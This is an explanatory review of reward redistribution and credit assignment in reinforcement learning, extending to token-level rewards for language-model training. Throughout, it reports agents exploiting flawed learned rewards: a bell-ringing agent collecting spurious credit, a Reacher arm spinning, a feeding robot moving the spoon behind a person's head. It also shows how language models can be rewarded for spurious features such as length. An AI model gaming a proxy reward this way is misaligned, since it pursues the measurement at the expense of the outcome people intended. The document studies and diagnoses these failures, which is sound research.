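If the agent discounts later rewards, redistribution can change which policy is best even when the redistributed rewards sum exactly to the original return. In a task that gives its only reward at a fixed final step, discounting shrinks every return by the same factor, so the policies keep their order. After redistribution, the discounted total also depends on the steps at which the credit model has placed the reward.

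In the earlier case, RUDDER gives +2 at the bell and −2 at the door, so ringing gains nothing overall. But if the door comes 100 steps after the bell and the agent discounts by 0.99 per step, the −2 counts for only −0.73 when the agent rings, so ringing gains 1.27. If ringing also lowered the final reward by 1, that loss would count for only 0.37, and the agent would still ring even though doing so lowers the true return.

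Methods commonly redistribute reward using an undiscounted sum and then train the agent with discounting. Ren and colleagues fit the undiscounted sum of the learned rewards to the return, then train the agent on their discounted sum. Corcoll and colleagues' method preserves each episode's undiscounted total but allows the agent to discount rewards afterwards.

*Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026), a paper on using language-model servers to help stabilise the power grid, gives a condition that does work with discounting. It divides each episode into segments and requires the new rewards in each segment to have the same discounted sum as the old ones. A correction must therefore grow with the delay. For example, the final step would have to subtract about 5.5 to cancel a credit of 2 that the agent received 100 steps earlier.

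### How much can the agent lose?

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true return and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest redistributed return. Since $\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[M]$, the loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ is exactly

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[M] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[M]\big) - \big(\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big).$$

The second bracket cannot be negative, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest redistributed return. If the expected mismatch lies between $-d$ and $d$ for every policy, the first bracket is at most $2d$, and therefore

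$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2d.$$

In the bell example, ringing three times has a mismatch of 15, while fetching the key and ringing once has a mismatch of 0. The redistributed returns differ by 5, so the loss is $15 - 5 = 10$.

No smaller bound holds in general. If one policy has a true return of 10 and a mismatch of −3, and another has a true return of 4 and a mismatch of +3, both have a redistributed return of 7. The agent may choose the second and lose 6 in true return, which is $2d$. A mismatch that is the same for every policy does no harm, however large, because only differences between policies affect the choice.

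The difficulty is that training reveals little about $d$, which has to cover every policy. Let $L$ be the mean squared mismatch on the training episodes. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which any episode is more likely under a new policy than in the training data. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[M]\big| \le \sqrt{C\,L}.$$

For a policy similar to the old ones, $C$ is close to 1 and a low training error is reassuring. But $C$ can grow exponentially with episode length. If the old policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new one always takes the same sequence of actions, that sequence is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely as before. A typical mismatch of 0.01 in training would then allow an expected mismatch of about 10 under the new policy. If the new policy produces episodes that never occurred in training, such as those with three rings, $C$ is infinite and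 even zero training error gives no bound.

Testing the model on more episodes from the old policy would not help, because they would contain the same behaviour. Training the agent also makes large errors more likely to matter, because it moves the policy towards episodes with a high redistributed reward, including those that the model overrates.

### Paying the difference at the end

The most direct fix is residual correction, which RUDDER adds after the last step so that the total redistributed reward equals the true return. In the bell example, the correction is −15 after three rings, +5 after fetching the key without ringing, and 0 in the two kinds of training episode. Ringing three times then earns a total of 0.

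In their experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues also used a version that spreads the correction evenly over the episode. The three-ring episode has five steps (entering, three rings and trying the door), so each step receives a correction of −3. Each ring earns +2, and entering and trying the door earn −3 each. The total is again 0, but an agent that values actions by their immediate reward would still learn to ring under either version.

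Agents that estimate later rewards can make the same mistake if the state does not record how much credit they have received. Suppose the agent has left the key and rung the bell once, and the state records whether the bell has rung but not how often. A second ring earns 5 and lowers the final correction by 5, but it leads to the same recorded state as staying silent. Temporal-difference learning gives that state a single value, so it rates ringing 5 higher than staying silent. Monte Carlo learning avoids the error because its totals include this reduction in the final correction.

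Adding a running total of credit to the state would solve this problem. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use the same technique for the reverse conversion, from a task with immediate rewards to one with a single delayed reward. They add the total reward so far to the state so that the state still determines the final reward.

They also offer a way to remove misleading immediate rewards. The agent learns to predict the redistributed reward still to come and receives any change in this prediction as an additional reward. If ringing earns +2 now and −2 at the door, the prediction falls from 0 to −2 at the ring and returns to 0 at the door. The additional rewards are therefore −2 and +2, which cancel both errors without changing the total. This works only once the agent has learned to predict the later reward.

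Residual correction has drawbacks even when it works as intended. The correction is itself a delayed reward, so the agent again faces the problem of delayed reward for whatever part of the return the model got wrong. The correction also includes all the randomness in the return that the model could not predict. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that, early in learning, one cannot tell the model's errors from random reward.

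### Potential-based shaping

Another way to protect the best policy is to keep the environment's reward and add only terms that cancel over the episode. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number assigned to each state. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, with discount factor $\gamma$, the agent receives the additional reward

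$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of every final state is 0, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no policy can change, so the potential can be entirely wrong without affecting which policy is best.

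One could use the false credit for the bell safely by setting the potential to 0 before the bell first rings and to 5 afterwards. Without discounting, the added reward is 5 for the first ring, 0 for further rings, and −5 at the end of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 4.5 for the first ring, −0.5 for each further step with the potential at 5, and −5 at the end. If there is one step between the first ring and the end, the discounted sum is $4.5 - 0.45 - 4.05 = 0$. The factor $\gamma$ in the formula thus prevents the gain from discounting described above.

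The protection holds because the discounted total of the additional reward over a whole run is the same for every policy, even though individual moves around a loop can earn positive rewards. In tasks that never end, this also requires the potential to be bounded. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common misstatement that the additional reward must be zero around every loop.

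If the bell's potential stayed at 5 at the end of the episode, the agent would keep the 5 and have a reason to ring the bell. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for teams of cooperating agents, therefore sets the potential of final states to 0. Its potential comes from credit scores that change during training. It relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee also holds for changing potentials, provided the reward subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. If an update lowered the bell's potential from 5 to 2 during an episode and the agent lost only 2 afterwards, it would keep 3.

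Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward for moves between states may make a worse policy optimal. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task. Skalse and colleagues extended the result by working out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies. RUDDER is consistent with the converse because its final correction depends on the whole episode, not on a single move.

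The drawback of shaping is that the original reward still arrives late. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that uses the potential to set its initial action values. The potential therefore works like a first guess at those values. A wrong guess is safe because experience can overwrite it, but the learner still has to propagate the real reward back from the end.

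Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested this in a grid world where only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right moves give a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any others give 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned much faster than several shaping methods whose potentials came from the reward redistribution, so how the agent uses learned credit can matter as much as the credit itself.

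Later processing of the rewards can also weaken the guarantee. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, adds a difference in potential to the reward but then rescales rewards across a group of attempts at the same task. The paper therefore calls the shaping theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

### Does TAR² keep the best policy whatever the model's accuracy?

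Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR2*, apply redistribution to teams of agents that receive one shared reward at the end. Their credit model gives each step a weight and divides that step's share among the agents with a second set of weights. Agent $i$ receives

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_t\; G$$

at step $t$. The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step. The rewards of the whole team therefore add up to $G$ however inaccurate the model is. An episode with three rings and no key would earn nothing, because every weight would multiply a return of 0.

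The abstract of a revised version, *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the method as equivalent to potential-based shaping and concludes that it preserves the optimal policy "regardless of model accuracy". For a single agent, the conclusion follows more simply from the weights adding up to 1, which makes the total redistributed reward equal to the true return.

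Kapoor and colleagues' proof in the first version does not support the claim for teams. It defines an agent's potential at step $t$ as the reward the agent has received up to then. This potential depends on the final return and on weights that the model computes from the end of the episode, so it is not a function of the current state. It also does not return to 0 at the end. Any reward is the change in its own running total, so the same argument would also justify the reward of 5 for every ring.

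An agent can raise its redistributed reward without raising the true return because its share of the return can vary between episodes. Suppose a footballer can pass, for a team reward of 10, or shoot, for a team reward of 8. If the model gives the footballer a tenth of the credit after a pass and nine tenths after a shot, the footballer receives 1 for passing and 7.2 for shooting, even though passing earns the team more.

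| Action | Team reward | Footballer's share | Share plus team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Shoot | 8 | 7.2 | 15.2 |

Passing is better for the team, but shooting gives the footballer more reward. This remains true if the footballer also receives the original team reward, which the formula in the proof includes. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that redistribution shrinks each agent's policy gradient without changing its direction. They treat the agent's share as a constant factor, but in this example it depends on the action. Raising the probability of passing increases the team's return but lowers the footballer's own return.

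*Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer) also gives an example in which individual and shared redistributed rewards motivate different policies. Training every agent on the team's full reward at each step would avoid the conflict but would not distinguish between the agents' contributions.

The experiments suggest that requiring the redistributed rewards to add up to the true return is useful. Kapoor and colleagues tested the method in three scenarios from a football simulator and three from a simplified StarCraft combat game, and it outperformed the rival redistribution methods in all six. When they removed the requirement, learning became unstable and ended with worse policies. But results from particular games cannot show that the best policy is the same whatever the weights are.

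*RREDCoT* (2026), which redistributes rewards over a language model's reasoning, also requires its weights to add up to 1. It says that several variants of GRPO, a common training algorithm for such models, break this condition and so change the optimal policy. Breaking the condition can change the optimal policy but doesn't have to, as uniform division showed.

### Refitting the model on the agent's own episodes

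A method that doesn't guarantee that its redistributed rewards sum to the return can still correct its errors if it keeps learning. In the loop Ren and colleagues describe, the agent gathers episodes, the model refits its rewards to the returns, and the agent trains on the new rewards. If the agent exploits an error in the rewards, the resulting episodes give the model data to correct it.

In the bell example, the original episodes require only that the weights for the key and the bell add up to 10. An episode with three rings, no key and a return of 0 adds a second equation:

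$$w_K + w_B = 10, \qquad 3\,w_B = 0.$$

The only exact solution assigns 10 to the key and 0 to the bell. The agent rang the bell without the key, which separated two events that always occurred together in the old data.

This lasts only if the method keeps the old episodes. Suppose the agent goes back to fetching the key but still rings once. If the model is then retrained from scratch on only the latest episodes, fetching the key and ringing always occur together in its data, and it may return to the equal split. The agent would then have a reason to ring three times again, and the cycle could repeat.

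Refitting also corrects errors in one direction much more readily than in the other. If it succeeds, the expected mismatch for the agent's current policy is close to 0. The loss formula then gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le -\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[M].$$

The bound falls from $2d$ to $d$, and the remaining term is the amount by which the model undervalues the best policy. Suppose a lever opens a second room with a reward of 20, but the few training episodes in which the agent pulled it ended before the agent reached that reward, so the model gives the lever no credit. An agent that already earns 10 with the key has no reason to pull the lever, so its new episodes keep earning 10 and never include the reward of 20. The agent tries behaviour that the model overrates, which produces the data needed to correct the model, but discovering underrated behaviour requires deliberate exploration.

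Stopping the model's training is riskier without residual correction, because the gap between the redistributed reward and the true return can then keep growing as the agent moves away from the behaviour in the training data.

### Why learning can stall even if the best policy is unchanged

Theorem 1 concerns which policy is best and does not guarantee that the agent will find it. If every policy keeps its expected return, the exact policy gradient stays the same. Learning can therefore still stop at any policy that small changes do not improve. For example, if a door needs two keys and the agent almost never takes either, taking one of them more often barely raises the expected return, however the model divides the reward.

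Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the credit model and the value estimates converge together. They cannot show in general that the result is optimal, because "locally stable attractors may not correspond to optimal policies". Both may therefore stop changing even though a better policy exists.

Wrong credit can also prevent an agent from learning which action is better. Suppose that a model redistributes the reward after each four-step episode ends and gives the whole return to the first step, entering the room. Successful episodes earn 10 on entering and failed ones earn 0, so every total is right. But most policy-gradient methods credit an action only with rewards from that step onwards, on the assumption that an action cannot affect earlier rewards. By the time the agent chooses whether to take the key, any reward of 10 has already been given. Both choices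 receive 0 from then on, so the agent learns nothing about whether to take the key.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if the expected reward at each step depends only on the episode up to that step. Differences between running predictions meet this condition. Their correction, which is spread evenly over the episode, does not, because it changes early rewards according to the final outcome. The weights in TAR² also depend on the end of the episode. With equal weights and a single agent, the agent would receive 2.5 per step in a successful four-step episode, so 7.5 of the total 10 would come at or after the choice of the key. The agent would still learn to take the key, but the learning signal would be a quarter weaker than in the original task.

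## Does wrong credit harm agents in practice?

In published experiments, wrong credit often does no visible harm. For example, simulated robots learned to run well with methods that divide the return without identifying what caused it. But in other experiments, robots collected large amounts of learned reward while failing at their task. These results conflict less than they seem to because the experiments differ in their tasks, their training signals, and whether the reward model keeps learning alongside the agent.

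### Learning to run on evenly divided reward

Much of the evidence comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which bodies such as a two-legged walker or a "half-cheetah" learn to run forwards for up to 1,000 steps. The standard tasks give a reward at every step, mostly for forward speed. To study delayed reward, researchers withhold these rewards and give their sum at the end. The delay makes the tasks much harder. When Gangwani and colleagues gradually increased the delay in two of these tasks, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, did progressively worse.

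Ren and colleagues compared RRD with IRCR, RUDDER and two other methods on these tasks, with 30 runs per method. RRD generally learned fastest and ended with the best policies. But they describe IRCR, which simply divides each return equally, as the best earlier method. RUDDER also did worse than RRD, even though its final correction preserves the best policy and RRD isn't guaranteed to do so. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting returns over long episodes and to RUDDER's need for fresh episodes from the current policy.

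A version of RRD trained only to match the returns, without the penalty on uneven rewards, did worse in most tasks than the version with the penalty. Sampling only one step at a time, which amounts to uniform division, generally did worse than sampling many. The most useful credit therefore lay between an exact fit to the returns and an equal split across steps.

Uniform division suits running tasks especially well. If a robot runs at a constant speed, every step contributes the same amount, so an equal split is correct. Suppose instead that the speed at each step is the episode's typical speed plus an independent fluctuation, and that the two have equal variance. A step that is 2 units faster than average then tends to come from an episode that is 1 unit faster than average, so uniform division credits it with 1 extra unit instead of 2. On average, this halves the differences in credit between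 steps, but faster steps still get more. Such tasks cannot show how well a method works when a single step decides the return, as taking the key does.

Some wrong credit is harmless because the agent has no reason to go where it applies. Gangwani and colleagues showed this in a 50-by-50 grid. The agent had to walk from one corner region to another, and its only reward depended on its final distance from the goal. IRCR's rewards became reasonable along the diagonal path to the goal but stayed imprecise in the other two corners. The agent still learned faster than one trained on the original reward.

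Ren and colleagues checked the credit as well as the scores. They sampled 1,000 steps from the first million steps of training and compared the learned reward with the distance the robot moved forwards. The two were highly correlated, so the credit was roughly right. However, forward motion is the main source of reward in these tasks, and there was no planted distractor that could have received credit instead.

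They also tried four Atari games with the whole score withheld until the end, using five runs per method. RRD did best in three, but IRCR beat it in Road Runner. They suggest IRCR gained from not having to train a reward network on images.

### When neighbouring steps earn similar rewards

Robots usually change their speed gradually, so the reward at one step is a good guide to the reward at the next. Xiao and Jiao measured the correlation between consecutive rewards in 11 environments. It was 0.97 for a humanoid learning to stand up, 0.92 for Hopper, 0.88 for Walker2d and 0.54 for HalfCheetah, but only 0.01 for Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target. They conclude that credit models should account for this dependence.

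Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, developed this idea. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated, and here the points are state-action pairs $x$ and $x'$:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

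Here $\sigma_f^2$ sets how much rewards vary, and $\ell$ sets how far apart two pairs can be and still have similar rewards. To train the model, Xiao and Yu give each step a target, which is the true return minus the rewards predicted for all other steps. If $\mu_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, the error at step $i$ is

$$\Big(G - \sum_{t\neq i}\mu_t\Big) - \mu_i = G - \sum_t \mu_t.$$

The right-hand side is the return mismatch with its sign reversed, and it is the same for every step. The kernel therefore only determines how the steps share a single correction, and adds no information about which step caused the return. For example, if two steps have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with a third, each of the two receives about half as much of the correction as the third. If the predicted rewards add up to the true return, the correction is zero, so a model that splits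 the credit equally between the key and the bell would keep doing so.

Xiao and Yu tested the method on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d, with five runs each. It did better than IRCR, RRD and SAC without redistribution on all four. They did not compare it with Generative Return Decomposition, a causal method that had already beaten IRCR and RRD on similar tasks. They chose the four tasks because not every MuJoCo environment suits a model of correlated rewards, so the results may not hold on other tasks.

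The results also leave the role of the correlations unclear. The gain was largest on HalfCheetah, which of the four environments has the weakest correlation between neighbouring rewards. Correlated rewards are also consistent with the simpler models, although both papers suggest otherwise, because a network that predicts reward from the current state and action will give similar rewards to neighbouring steps whenever their states are similar. The kernel may help by making the learned reward smoother, much as RRD's penalty does.

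### RUDDER on 52 Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a wider range of tasks by training PPO with and without redistribution on 52 Atari games, with three runs per game. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and the lower in 23. If each game were a coin toss, RUDDER would win at least 29 about a quarter of the time. It did better on learning speed, leading in 32 games and trailing in 20.

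The average hides large differences between games. The table gives final scores for some of them, with the explanations that Arjona-Medina and colleagues offer.

| Game | PPO alone | With RUDDER | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 | Credit for actions that steer the ball |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | Credit for surfacing to refill oxygen |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | Credit for moving towards the treasure |
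| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 | Spurious redistributed reward |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 | Explaining away |
| Q*bert | 28,763 | 16,631 | Overfitting to the first levels |

RUDDER helped most where rewards arrive late, as its theory predicts. It made no difference in Skiing, which Synthetic Returns solved in its best runs.

Hero and Double Dunk are evidence that wrong credit can harm agents in practice, and the method's developers made the diagnosis themselves. But they do not report how much of the lost score each error caused, and an LSTM that learns slowly or overfits can also lower a score.

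The Atari agents also had a safeguard. After scaling returns to lie between −10 and 10, Arjona-Medina and colleagues computed a quality score from the model's final prediction $\hat g_T$:

$$q = 1 - \frac{|G - \hat g_T|}{2},$$

with negative values set to 0. The agent then learned from a mixture of advantages, with weight $q$ on the redistributed reward and $1-q$ on the original one. If the prediction was off by 1, each counted for half. If it was off by 2 or more, the agent used only the original reward. Any damage from spurious reward in Hero must therefore have occurred mostly while the predicted totals were roughly right.

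### Robots that earned the wrong reward

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a related problem. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained networks to assign a reward to each step, but from comparisons between whole episodes and not from their returns. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the sum of the learned rewards in episode $\tau$, the model's probability that episode $B$ is better than episode $A$ is

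$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}.$$

Tien and colleagues used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. To get varied episodes, they took a skilled policy and replaced a varying share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They then used the true reward to decide which episode of each pair was better. The 324 episodes gave 52,326 comparisons.

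A new agent then trained for a million steps on rewards from the trained reward network, which was kept frozen. The table compares this agent with one trained on the true reward, with results averaged over three runs. Accuracy is the share of comparisons between new episodes that the reward network predicted correctly.

| Task | Accuracy | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
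|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

To rule out the possibility that the poor agent had simply failed to learn, Tien and colleagues scored both agents with the learned reward. In Reacher, the agent trained on that reward scored 45.0, while the agent that reached the target scored only 3.4. The first agent had therefore learned to do what the reward network rewarded. The worse agent also scored higher in the other two tasks.

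In an experiment by Tien and colleagues, a Reacher agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. The true reward depends only on the distance from the arm's tip to the target and on the effort the arm uses, but the reward network also received distractor features, including joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training episodes, so the network gave a little credit for it. The agent spun far faster than any robot in those episodes, which turned this small error into a large predicted reward. Performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed distractor features.

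Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the main error involved a feature that matters to the task, so a list of distractors would not have revealed it. In most training episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon in one direction instead of getting it close to the mouth. The agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

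More data did not reliably help either. In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and the agent's success rate from 4% to 10%, but its true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, the same increase raised the success rate from 6% to 60%. Across their experiments, Tien and colleagues found that accuracy on new comparisons poorly predicted how well the agent would do.

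Another Feeding experiment tested the effect of hiding a cause from the reward network. When the network did not receive the features describing the food, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With those features, it succeeded 97% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of its attempts without observing the food, so the reward network can need information that the agent does not.

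### Comparisons and returns

These results do not apply directly to reward redistribution, because a comparison contains less information than a return. When the key and the bell always occur together, returns of 10 and 0 mean that their credits must add up to 10, but a comparison requires only that the sum be positive.

New episodes are also less informative. As shown earlier, an episode with three rings, no key and a return of 0 forces the credit for the bell to 0. A comparison that ranks this episode below one with the key and a single ring requires only

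$$w_K + w_B > 3w_B,$$

so the key must get more than twice as much credit as the bell. A model that gives 9 to the key and 1 to the bell would satisfy this condition.

The reward network in the table's experiments also stopped learning before the agent started. RRD and IRCR update their rewards as the agent collects new episodes, so their rewards would soon have reflected the low return from spinning. A redistribution method can also apply a final correction like RUDDER's, which isn't possible with comparisons alone because they don't provide the true return.

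The task matters too. Tien and colleagues repeated their experiment on HalfCheetah, one of the running tasks used to test redistribution. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was again higher for the worse policy. With 7,140, it was about equal for the two policies, and with 52,326 it was clearly higher for the better one. They attribute this result to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input. Good results on running tasks are therefore weak evidence that credit would be right in tasks where reward depends on several conditions at once.

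Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, later found similar failures in six small grid worlds that they built with deliberate spurious cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In episodes where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a sign of success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three worlds, a cue such as the colour of a key or the position of a goal is reliable about 90% of the time in training but not in testing.

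With five runs per task, the methods differed mainly in how often the reward network learned the false goal. In a grid with lava, standard training gave an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because some runs learned the right goal and others did not. Chen and colleagues raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0 by choosing the most informative comparisons between episodes. They say the statistical evidence for their method is not particularly strong, and no method did well on the task of walking to a particular door.

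### Why scores are not enough

A high score does not show that the credit was right. An agent can score well when the return is divided uniformly across steps, even if that credit is wrong at almost every step. It may also never visit the states where the errors matter. Refitting can remove an error before the final evaluation, but only after the agent has wasted many episodes because of it.

A low score can come from the agent's training rather than from wrong credit. With 52,326 comparisons, the HalfCheetah agent trained on the learned reward had a true return of 1,237, against 3,447 for the agent trained on the true reward. But the learned reward ranked the two agents correctly, giving 816 to the better one and 191 to the worse, so the fault lay in the agent's training. The ranking of methods can also depend on the task's details, as it did in Skill versus Luck when the researchers added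 noise.

### Measuring the credit directly

Researchers can track the return mismatch throughout training if they measure it on each new batch of episodes before refitting the model or adding any final correction. If the redistributed return rises while the true return falls, the agent is exploiting an error. Arjona-Medina and colleagues computed the size of the mismatch during their Atari experiments, but used it to decide how far to trust the model. Tien and colleagues compared learned and true returns for two finished policies. They could compare only the rankings, because a reward learned from comparisons between episodes has no fixed scale.

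A small mismatch does not show that the credit within an episode is right. Explaining away, for instance, leaves every total correct. To test a suspected distractor, researchers would have to intervene on it. In the running example, they could make the agent ring in a random half of its episodes and stay silent in the rest, then compare the effect on the redistributed return $\hat G$ with the effect on the true return:

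$$\mathbb{E}[\hat G \mid do(B=1)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat G \mid do(B=0)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[G \mid do(B=1)] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid do(B=0)].$$

If the model splits the credit equally between the key and the bell, the first difference is 5 and the second is 0. The second difference isn't always 0, because ringing the bell might make the agent more likely to take the key. Researchers should also record the credit assigned when the agent rings the bell, since errors that cancel in the total can still mislead the agent.

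Several studies have done part of this test. Tien and colleagues traced the spinning to joint speed by calculating how the learned reward responds to small changes in each input feature. They also retrained the reward network without the distractors. Chen and colleagues varied how often the planted cues were reliable, but they mainly reported the agents' returns rather than the credit for each cue. The near-zero credit for apples in Raposo and colleagues' key-to-door task does not test this, because the apples were never correlated with opening the door.

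The remaining test is to freeze the credit model and apply it to episodes from a different policy. Tien and colleagues ran this test with EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions and ignores differences known to leave the best policy unchanged. On the kind of episodes used to train the reward networks, a large network was closer to the true reward (0.21) than a small one (0.23). On the episodes that agents produced while training on the learned reward, the large network was further from the true reward (0.71) than the small one (0.60).

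This test needs no special measure for redistribution, because the environment provides the true return of every episode. Ren and colleagues' check of forward motion used steps from the agent's own training, so it does not show how their model would score a policy that behaves differently. They could have tested this by saving the model at several points in training and applying each copy to episodes from later agents, a random policy, and an agent trained on the original per-step rewards. In MuJoCo, they could also have compared the model's rewards with the original ones at every step, since they withheld the original rewards only from the learner.

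## What goes wrong when a language model's final reward is spread over its steps?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the whole response is an episode. The reward usually arrives only after the last token. In mathematics and programming, a program called a verifier checks the final answer. For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the complete response.

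The training algorithm GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the response gets the same $A_i$. If half of the responses are right, each token in a right response gets +1 and each token in a wrong one gets −1. *ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reinforces a misstep as strongly as the later step that corrects it, and penalises sound work along with the mistake that led to the wrong answer. Longer tasks make the problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes agents that take from 10 to more than 100 turns, each with a call to the model and a reply from the environment. Researchers therefore divide the reward among tokens, segments of reasoning or tool calls,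 so that training mainly changes the steps that mattered.

Hindsight methods that condition on the full later state cannot do this. That state contains every earlier token, so each sequence of tokens leads to a different state, and in that case HCA reduces to REINFORCE.

### What the bell looks like in text

In text, the distractor events are features that can accompany good answers without making them good, such as length, headings and bullet points, a confident tone, or a restatement of the question.

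Suppose a credit model is trained on equal numbers of responses from two language models. The stronger model opens with "Certainly" 90% of the time and is right 90% of the time. The weaker model opens with "Certainly" 10% of the time and is right 10% of the time. The opening doesn't affect the answer in either model. A response that opens with "Certainly" is then right with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, compared with 0.5 overall. A perfect running prediction would therefore give the opening a credit of +0.32. All of that credit is spurious, because the confounder, which model wrote the response, affects both the opening and the chance of a right answer.

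This confounding disappears if all the responses come from the model being trained, because that model generates each token from only the prompt and the earlier text, and the credit model receives both.

### Crediting each token with the change in a score

*Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* introduces RED, which applies RUDDER's rule to an ordinary reward model. If $R(x, y_{\le t})$ is the model's score for the prompt $x$ and the response up to token $t$, that token receives

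$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

RED uses the existing reward model's output at every token instead of only the last, so it needs no new model. In the paper's illustration, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response begins "Yes" and scores 0.80. RED assigns 0.40 of that 0.80 to "Yes" and no more than 0.10 to any other token.

The changes in score add up to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt. The prompt's score is the same for all responses to it, so their ranking does not change. RED preserves the reward model's score, which can differ from a person's judgement. If the reward model overrates long responses, they will still earn too much reward after redistribution.

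Wrong scores for unfinished responses do less damage than one might expect, provided that training counts all later rewards without discounting. The rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \tilde r_k = R(x,y) - R(x,y_{\le t-1}).$$

The subtracted score depends only on the text before token $t$, so it acts as a baseline. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, even when the score is wrong, but can add a lot of noise.

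GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses to a set of general questions with responses from the same models before reinforcement learning. With LLaMA-7B, ordinary PPO won 33.5% of comparisons and lost 31.5%, while PPO with RED won 59.5% and lost 20.5%. With the newer LLaMA3-8B, RED raised the average reward-model score from 3.97 to 5.63 but barely improved the results of GPT-4's comparisons. Wins rose from 38% to 44.5% and losses from 25.5% to 31.5%, so the margin of wins over losses grew only from 12.5 percentage points to 13.

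### Why a reward model can misjudge an unfinished response

RED depends on the assumption that a model trained on judgements of whole responses can also supply rewards for single tokens. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) calls this the partial-reward assumption. The usual training gives little reason to expect it to hold. Like the reward networks of Tien and colleagues, the model learns from comparisons, but it scores a response with a single output at the last token instead of a sum over steps. The training loss uses only these final scores, so it does not determine the scores at earlier tokens.

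In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested seven reward models of different sizes. Their scores identified the better of two complete responses 84% to 94% of the time. Scores taken halfway through the responses did so 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The scores also change sharply from one token to the next. For the model based on Qwen3 4B, the average squared change was 8.12, which means a typical change of about 2.8. RED would use these changes as token rewards. Nikulkov's correction reduced the average squared change to 0.26, or a typical change of about 0.5.

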